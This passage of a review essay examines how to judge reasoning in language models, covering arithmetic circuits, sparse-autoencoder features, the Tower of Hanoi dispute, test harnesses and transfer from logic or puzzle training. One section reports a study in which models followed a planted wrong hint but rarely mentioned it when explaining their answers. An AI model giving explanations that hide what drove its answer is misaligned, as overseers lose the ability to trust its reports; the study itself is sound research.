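A method can also look untidy because researchers have analysed it with the wrong tool. Small networks that had learned to multiply and take the remainder seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies, whereas networks that had learned addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to a form of analysis that suits addition but not multiplication. When dividing by 7, for example, every remainder from 1 to 6 is also the remainder of some power of 3, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. The number 2 corresponds to 3²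 and 6 to 3³, so 2 × 6 corresponds to 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the researchers analysed the network in terms of these exponents, they found a clock method again.

Different networks may also learn different methods for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which changing the training settings changed the method a network learned, even for addition with remainders. An explanation of how one model does arithmetic may therefore not hold for another.

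### Features that seem to track reasoning

Reasoning in general is harder to study than addition because there is no agreed list of methods to look for. Many researchers have looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations by combining a few "features" at a time from thousands. They treat a feature as a reasoning feature if it is much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain words such as "wait" and "therefore" more often, so the feature may be responding to those words rather than to reasoning.

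Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must activate on text that contains reasoning, stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and remain active on paraphrases of that reasoning. They took the 100 most promising features from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

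They tested 248 of the remaining features with counterexamples written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some were passages without reasoning that strongly activated a feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that left it almost inactive. None of the 248 features counted as genuine. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

This is strong evidence against labelling a feature from a simple comparison of texts, but weak evidence about whether the models reason. Ma, Liang and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread across many features. They also show mathematically, in a simplified setting, why a sparse autoencoder would favour a recurring word over something that takes a different form in each argument. Their test was also demanding. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that tracked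 reasoning fairly well might still have failed. It would help to know how many features for plainer concepts, such as French text, would pass the same test.

### What would count against an internal explanation

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for claims that a model uses a particular piece of information. The test case is a planted hint that names a wrong option. The hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned it when they explained their answers afterwards. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the hint still affected the computation behind the explanation, and matched each kind of evidence with a control:

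| Evidence | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Use other components of similar general importance |
| Activations copied from the answering stage change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Copy activations from a run with a different hint |
| Editing a pattern that predicts the hint changes the explanation | Any pattern found this way would do the same | Find a pattern in the same way from scrambled labels |

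The last control uses Hewitt and Liang's random labels to test an intervention. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of activity that predicted the hint almost perfectly. Removing it shifted the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation more than removing a random pattern did. But removing a pattern found from scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of the shift had little to do with the hint. The shift was also only about 0.3% as large as the effect of changing the hint itself.

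To pass, an intervention must have a clear effect, and the control must produce clearly less than half of that effect. Only one result passed, in a fourth model. The edit in that case was roughly three to twelve times as large as the edits in the controls, which might explain the difference in effect. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established", because the model could be using the information in a way that the edit missed.

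Those four models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and Nanda and colleagues' network had one layer and was trained on a single task. Anthropic examined a commercial model, but its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A researcher needed several hours to understand what the method captured on a prompt of a few dozen words, and a modern model's reasoning trace can run to thousands of words.

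## When failure hides an ability

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object hanging in the air without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, but they can't control their hands well enough to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to separate missing knowledge from other causes of failure.

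Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that when a language model succeeds, AI researchers look for a shortcut that could explain the success, but when it fails, they usually conclude that it lacks the ability. Psychologists who study people look for other explanations in both cases. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that AI researchers are trying to avoid reading human abilities into machines, and they doubt that one bias can correct another. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics examine the machine's performance closely but seldom ask how well people do on the same task.

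### What can get in the way

Millière and Rathkopf hold that an obstacle excuses a failure only if it lowers the score and is separate from the ability being tested. They describe three kinds of obstacle that affect language models.

- **Task demands.** A test may require something extra, such as understanding a question about grammar when the tester only wants to know whether the model can tell good sentences from bad ones. The form of the input can have the same effect, as when Beger and colleagues' models stated the right rule for a picture of a grid but put an object in slightly the wrong place.
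- **Too little computation.** In one puzzle, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model that can repeat its internal processing favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.
- **Interference.** Nanda and colleagues' small network had already learned to add on a clock face while its memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new sums.

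### Giving machines the same chance as people

Firestone's examples come from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people see no change, yet a network labels it a dog. This need not reflect a deep difference between human and machine vision, because the network receives the exact value of every pixel, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the alterations needed to fool the networks became visible to people, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog.

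Testers can also impose a machine's limitations on people. Some networks label apparently meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel" because they have to choose from a fixed list of objects. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is an easy standard to meet, but the result suggests that the fixed list explains part of the difference between people and networks.

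A fair comparison between people and networks sometimes needs different test materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy falls suddenly once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had selected the pieces to suit people. With pieces selected to suit a network, its accuracy fell just as suddenly.

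A similar mismatch affected a test of grammar. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models gave a higher probability to "holds" than to "hold" in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". Without "near the cabinet", the English models were almost always right. With the phrase added, they did worse than chance on some combinations of singular and plural nouns. The GPT-2 models, for example, failed when "man" was singular and the nouns on either side were plural. People also find these sentences hard, but in an earlier study they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grammar was brittle compared with people's.

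Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people in the human study had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. He therefore put a few examples in the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf report that language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human study.

It is debatable whether such examples reveal an ability or teach one. A few sentences can hardly teach English grammar, but they can indicate which noun the verb should match, much as instructions do for people. Examples can also introduce a shortcut. Three solved items made Llama 2 answer "entailment" to almost everything on HANS. Researchers similarly disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws out those a model already had.

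### Asking in an easier way

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, expected obstacles to hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, and tested each ability in two ways.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
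|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and intuitive answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two sentences is correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

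In an item of the second kind, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is $3, but the correct price is $1.50.

For all but the last-word task, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two tests in log odds:

gap = ln(right ÷ wrong, less demanding test) − ln(right ÷ wrong, more demanding test)

A model that scored 80% on the easier test and 50% on the harder one would have a gap of 1.39 in log-odds, while one that scored 90% and 80% would have a gap of 0.81. For the last word, the comparison used the log-probabilities the model gave to the right word.

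Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting an intuitive answer. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and last words at ten points in its training. The less demanding tests detected both abilities earlier.

Guessing could explain part of the gap. A model that guesses at random will pick the right one of two listed answers half the time but will almost never write it. The smallest models slightly preferred $1.50-type answers to $3-type ones, but they gave much more probability to answers of neither type, so the preference is weak evidence that they resisted intuition. The grammar results avoid this problem because guessing gives 50% on both tests. Two families of models scored barely above chance when asked which sentence was correct, though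 direct comparison generally gave higher scores.

An easier test can also make a shortcut possible again. One grammar item contrasts "Rachelle had bought that chair" with the same sentence ending in "chairs". A model that had learned only which words tend to follow each other would pass, because "that chairs" is rare. Hu and Frank accept that a less demanding test should measure the ability more purely, not just be more lenient.

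### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about a failure began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study used four puzzles that can be made steadily larger to test models that write long reasoning traces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

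To free the largest of n disks, the solver must first move the other n − 1 to the spare peg. The largest disk then takes one move, and the others have to move again to end up on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. A longer route was acceptable, but a single illegal move meant failure.

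Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy fell to about zero at eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none or almost none with nine. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, even though they mostly had plenty of their 64,000-token limit left. Including a solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers".

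### Length and small mistakes

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that the models may have run out of tokens, and estimated that each move takes about ten. The last column below instead shows how often a solver would finish without error if it got each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no errors |
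|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

The token limit makes thirteen disks impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than twelve in a revised version. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing one that wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there. That may account for some failures on large puzzles. But stopping early doesn't introduce wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came 40 to 50 moves into the eight-disk puzzle and about 100 moves into the ten-disk one.

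They argue that such early errors show length wasn't the problem. That doesn't follow, because a solver that is right 99% of the time will make its first error after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle. Its score will still collapse on longer puzzles, even if it is just as good at choosing the next move. They also made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token, and its score still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but not occasional mistakes in keeping track of the disks.

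This explanation does not account as well for why Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the complete ten-disk solution, so a solver following that procedure would make the same early moves in both cases. The difference in results suggests that Claude was not applying one method consistently to both sizes.

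### River crossings that nobody could make

In another of the puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen noticed that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these unsolvable versions as a failure.

The revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" drops the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that those need a larger boat. It also notes that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in just 11 moves. Claude's first error came as early as the fourth move, which neither the token limit nor a long run of small mistakes can explain.

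A puzzle's wording might hide a model's ability to solve it. In one reasoning trace for a river crossing with two pairs, Claude wrote that the rule was unclear, restated it, and then treated a legal first move as a violation. Testers could check this by stating the rule in several ways and asking the model which arrangements the rule allows before it tries the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings may be rare in the models' training data. If so, familiarity could explain why the models managed over 100 moves in one puzzle and only a few in another. That would support the view that they lacked a general method.

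### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. On this view, the models could solve the puzzle and failed only at writing out the moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for the Tower of Hanoi probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compare a model using tools to a student using software in an integration exam. Writing the program shows that the model has the procedure in some form, but is weak evidence that the model could have worked the procedure out. A better test would add an unusual rule, such as a ban on moving disks directly between the two outer pegs, so that the standard program fails.

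Including the procedure in the prompt may have made no difference because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the procedure they supplied for this puzzle was to try possible moves and back up when stuck. A model following it would still have to search, so the experiment doesn't show that models fail when they only have to carry out known steps.

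The finding that remains is narrower. Models from early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions, seem to have used inconsistent methods at different puzzle sizes, and failed at a short puzzle for reasons nobody has established. Later results have weakened the suggestion of a fundamental barrier. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that reasoning models went on to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Those successes don't prove that a model can write 1,023 correct moves, but they suggest that failing to do so is weak evidence about how well it can reason in mathematics.

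### Two scores for one model

The same question arises when a tester changes the software around a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It builds the prompts, processes the answers, keeps track of what has happened and runs any tools. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with a standard harness, and all of them with a harness adapted to that model.

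Both scores measure a model together with a harness. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, though equal conditions may suit some models more than others. The adapted harness may be better for finding out what this one model can do, provided it only removes obstacles. Keeping a record of earlier moves in a form the model can use would meet that condition, like giving a student pen and paper. Suggesting what kind of goal to look for would not, because it would do part of the reasoning that the test is meant to measure.

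Testers could separate these possibilities by adding the changes one at a time and trying the same harness with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also improved greatly, the harness might be solving part of the puzzle, or it might be removing an obstacle both models shared. Testing on new puzzles the harness's designers had never seen would show whether they had fitted the harness to the test. Whatever the answer, the 70% can't be a ceiling on the model's ability, because the same model does better with different software.

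### When an excuse is fair

If a defender can always blame an obstacle, no failure will ever count against a competence. Three steps make the defence testable:

1. Name the obstacle before running the new test, and explain why overcoming it is not part of the ability.
2. Remove the obstacle and keep everything else the same.
3. Predict how much the score will recover, and on which items.

While the obstacle is in place, systems with and without the ability may both fail, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is close to 1. Once the obstacle is removed, only a system with the ability should succeed. The tester also has to check that the help used to remove the obstacle doesn't give away the answer. One way is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability and see whether it still fails.

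Webb and colleagues argued that the GPT models failed on altered alphabets because they had trouble counting, and testers could check this claim in this way. Letting GPT-4 run code was too broad a remedy, because code can do more than count. Printing each letter's position beside it would be a narrower one. If counting was the obstacle, accuracy should recover on problems with altered alphabets and change little on problems with the usual alphabet, where the models already did well.

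Sometimes performance doesn't improve when the suspected obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as a good reason to think chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, since signing had removed the obvious obstacle.

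His example from machine vision is less secure. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks only had to choose between two labels, and poor eyesight could not explain why they did worse than people, so Firestone considered the difference deep. The researchers who ran the test had blamed the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards, without feedback. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later reported that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The nine networks' failure on a fair test was not enough to show that no network of their kind could pass it.

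## Whether training on one kind of inference improves others

A careful test can show that a model makes a particular inference, but not that this ability helps it with other tasks. To measure transfer, researchers train a model on one narrow task, test it on different ones, and compare it with a copy that had the same amount of training, but none that involved the inference. Many studies of transfer leave out this comparison.

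### Entailment as a core skill

The idea that one narrow inference could serve many purposes predates today's language models. In 2005 Ido Dagan and colleagues started a series of competitions in recognising entailment, arguing that many applications depend on it. A question-answering system, for example, needs a passage that entails its answer, and a summary should contain only what the original text entails.

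Large datasets of sentence pairs later made it possible to train models on entailment. In 2018 Jason Phang, Thibault Févry and Samuel Bowman fine-tuned BERT and similar models on MultiNLI or another intermediate task before fine-tuning them on a final task. Scores on the final task often rose, especially when it had few training examples. In 2020 Yada Pruksachatkun and colleagues tried 110 pairs of intermediate and final tasks. Intermediate tasks that required inference tended to help most, but some pairings lowered the final score.

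Ting-Yun Chang and Chi-Jen Lu then tried an intermediate task that needed no complex inference, which was to distinguish real text from text written by a language model. They reported in 2021 that this also improved results on a variety of tasks. A gain after training on entailment is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to infer, and the cues in entailment datasets make it weaker.

### Logic problems in made-up words

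Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, ran the best-controlled of the recent experiments. Their program, ScaleLogic, writes facts and rules in made-up words, such as "If Alice is abcde, then Alice is bcdef". The model has to pick which of four statements follows from them. The program first builds a proof of every statement, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one randomly chosen fact or rule. The wrong options are therefore hard to spot without looking for a proof.

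The researchers could set how deep the proofs were and how rich the logic was. The simplest version had only if-then rules. Richer versions added "and", "not" and "or" one at a time, and the richest also had rules that applied to anyone, not just a named person. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, then gave it eight tests of mathematics and science.

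Training on the richest logic, with proofs up to 14 steps deep, raised the average score on those tests from 49.4% to 60.1%. Training on if-then rules alone never raised it above 52.0%, even with proofs up to 96 steps deep. Part of that difference reflects the amount of training, but after about 100 rounds each, the richest logic had still added 6.3 points and if-then rules only 2.3.

Wang, Wang and colleagues then repeated the training on proofs up to eight steps deep, changing what the model was rewarded for:

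| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average of the eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for right answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for the answer's format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on worked proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

The runs with format-only and random rewards used the same problems and the same amount of training, but produced no gain. The improvement therefore can't come from seeing the problems, learning the answer format or reinforcement learning in general.

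The last row is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high, so each update could change the model much more. The worked proofs were also terse, and a model trained on them made about 7 statements per solution, compared with about 50 for the model rewarded for right answers. The model trained on proofs may have learned to answer every question tersely, which would hurt it in mathematics regardless of what it had learned about logic.

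Longer responses may also explain part of the successful transfer. The reward for right answers increased the average response from 1,700 tokens to 5,600, while the other two rewards shortened it. The model may have learned to work longer and check more, rather than to make better inferences. Training for a similar time on another kind of puzzle, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, raised the average score to 54.1%. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on ScaleLogic's particular kind of proof.

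### Fictional people and real questions

When the training material is made up, a model also can't improve simply by learning useful facts from it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?", along with arithmetic problems and logic puzzles. They then gave the models Wikipedia passages and asked real questions that required combining facts from several of them. The training improved the models' answers.

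Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, measured its overlap with the correct answer. On one test, HotpotQA, training on invented arithmetic problems raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 0.36 to 0.48. Training that rewarded only format raised it to 0.38, so most of the gain from the arithmetic problems came from something other than learning the format.

For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic training raised the score from 0.59 to 0.67, but the format-only reward raised it to 0.64. More than half of the larger model's gain on this test could therefore have come from format, although each score has a standard error of about 0.02. Kabra and colleagues write that format training did not help the Qwen3 models, and conclude that all of their transfer came from learning to combine facts. The format reward alone raised the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 0.02 to 0.43.

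### Puzzles and hard mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics. They then gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

| Stage | Right on a single attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
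|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% |
| After fine-tuning on worked puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 2.8% | 29% |
| The same, with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 3.2% | 36% |

The 32 attempts were meant to distinguish new abilities from greater reliability. If training only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, single attempts should improve but the last column should hardly change. The test can't fully separate the two, because a model with a 1-in-32 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 32 attempts 36% of the time.

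The rise from 16% to 36% is too large to attribute to chance, but it is less certain that the bonus helped. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model trained without it missed, though only 24 of its 512 attempts at those problems were correct. The model trained without the bonus solved nine that the other missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

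In the first stage, the model imitated worked puzzle solutions from a stronger model made by DeepSeek, and it may have picked up that model's working habits. Afterwards, it checked its work an average of 4.0 times per mathematics solution, up from 0.1. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025, an easier competition, rose from 9.4% to 27.0%, and reinforcement learning then added less than three points. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers to questions that need little inference would test whether these habits, rather than the puzzles themselves, explain the gains.

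Reinforcement learning on the puzzles then made some of those habits less common. The model wrote longer runs of calculation and checking, but proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and abandoned approaches 80% less often. With the bonus, it abandoned approaches as often as it had before reinforcement learning, but proposed tentative ideas about 60% as often.

Other puzzle studies have found less even gains. Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle and raised its average on seven mathematics tests from 44.5% to 48.2%. All of the net gain came from three of the tests. On one of them, AIME 2024, the score rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, or two more problems out of 30. Scores on the other four tests changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points.

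Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles about who is lying, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 56.4% to 68.4%. However, the instruction-trained version of the model scored 69.0% without training on these puzzles, so much of the apparent transfer may have been the base model learning to answer questions in the expected way. The same explanation fits their finding that training on programming raised the base model's score on a set of logic puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%, since the instruction-trained version scored 31.5% before that training.

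### Where the gains stop

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined over 20 models tuned for reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost some. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also used each method to train Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems.

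| Test | Before training | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly helped with programming and did not harm the rest. The planning result is probably misleading. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the base model's 10.7% is worse than guessing. The model must often have failed to give an answer in a usable form.

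This one test also distorts the "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues use, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. A version fine-tuned on shorter worked solutions got an index of 742, against 80 for reinforcement learning, even though it did worse on three of the four other reasoning tests. Its index was so high because it had gained little in mathematics while its planning score had risen more than sixfold.

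In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning. Across 18 models, it was associated with an average gain of 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and an average loss of 3.2 points elsewhere. A few models dominate these averages, including one that gained 30 points in the subject it had trained on and lost 23 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 lost accuracy even in the subjects they had trained on. The median gap between a model's two changes was only about 2.5 points.

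Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each in mathematics, programming, or subjects that depend on background knowledge. Mathematics training helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with questions about law, finance and medicine. They attribute this to differences in reasoning patterns, since mathematics and programming follow strict steps while legal questions call for interpretation. However, the copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects improved in mathematics and got worse in its own subjects. Its improvement in mathematics is hard to explain as the transfer of a learned skill, and seems more likely to be a general effect of the training.

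The starting model had already learned from the solutions of a stronger reasoning model, so it may have had little room for general improvement. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on Llama 3.2 3B, that model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other areas.

Transfer can also fail within a single task. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their models on proofs deeper than any in training, and allowed longer responses so the models had room to finish. The two models trained on the deepest proofs fell to chance at about three times their training depth.

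### Two opening tokens

Training might improve performance on other tasks without adding an ability, by making a model more likely to use one it already had. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) showed that fixing the first two tokens of a model's response and letting it write the rest can bring out such an ability without changing the model.

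The best opening the researchers found for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%. The openings contain no information about the problem. The researchers chose them without using any correct answers, by taking openings the model was already fairly likely to write and picking the one after which its repeated answers agreed most.

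Reinforcement learning seems to do something similar. Training on mathematics problems made these openings much more likely. The original and trained models' predictions on the same text differed most at the first two positions. Responses with the "Okay" opening were longer on average, but they were also more accurate than ordinary ones when cut to the same length.

The openings get their effect from training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces that Olmo-3-7B saw in the middle stage of its training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated part of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. When responses started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

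In the previous section's terms, the opening removes an obstacle, so Olmo-3-7B's original 42% understated what it could do. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning never adds an ability. The researchers studied models trained directly from a base model, not the longer training sequences that many developers use, and they found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Rewards by coin toss

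Random rewards also seem to bring out an existing ability. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

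Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, but a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Even if rewards are random, this asymmetry can favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to reason by writing code, which worked well on these problems.

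Contamination may also explain the gains. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated calculations. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded.

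*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination does not explain its results, because its training data is not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The model may still have seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that the effect depends on how strong the model is, and considers the matter unsettled. The studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

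*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect to look for dormant abilities. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens and the rewards were decided by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The proposed explanation is that the instruction prompts the model to behave as it would on a real problem, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce that behaviour.

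### What the transfer studies controlled for

These findings make a simple before-and-after comparison hard to interpret, especially for Qwen models, which many of the transfer studies used. The studies differ in what they compared the trained model with:

| Study | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | The same training with a format-only or random reward; fine-tuning on worked proofs |
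| Kabra and colleagues | Training with a format-only reward; fine-tuning on worked solutions |
| Huan and colleagues | Fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same problems |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | The model before training and after each stage |
| Hu and colleagues; Li and colleagues | The model before training, and copies trained on other subjects |
| Wong and colleagues | The model before training, and copies trained on single puzzles |

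Models may also transfer a shortcut from one task to another. The models that Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned on CLadder also improved on CounterBench, but a classifier that saw only surface features outperformed all of them on CounterBench. The made-up words and randomly broken proofs in ScaleLogic reduce this risk, and its problems seem unlikely to share surface features with competition mathematics.

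The ScaleLogic controls are the strongest evidence that practice at making correct inferences can improve performance on other tasks, but they don't show that the model acquired a new ability. A reward for right answers reinforces whichever of a model's existing habits produce them, whereas a random reward carries no information about which habits are useful. If Qwen3-4B could already reason carefully at length but seldom did, training on logic problems would have made it do so more often, and its mathematics would have improved too.

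The method of Wang, Dravid and colleagues could help distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would search for the opening that works best for the untrained model, then use it when comparing that model with the logic-trained model on the mathematics tests. If the two did equally well, the training may only have made an existing method more likely. If the trained model stayed ahead even when it used the same opening, that would be better evidence that it had learned something new. The search takes little compute, since Wang, Dravid and colleagues chose from 20 candidate openings using 30 problems, but it could miss an ability that needs more than two tokens to bring out.

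## Whether narrow competences add up to general reasoning

Narrow competence could matter for general reasoning in two ways, even if training on one kind of inference never improved another. Success on a narrow test might predict broader ability, so that a model that scores well on entailment would probably reason well on other tasks too. Reliable narrow steps might also combine into general reasoning, even if success at any one step doesn't predict broader ability. These claims are separate, since a pocket calculator's sums are useful in many larger tasks but don't indicate what else it can do.

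### What a reasoning score should predict

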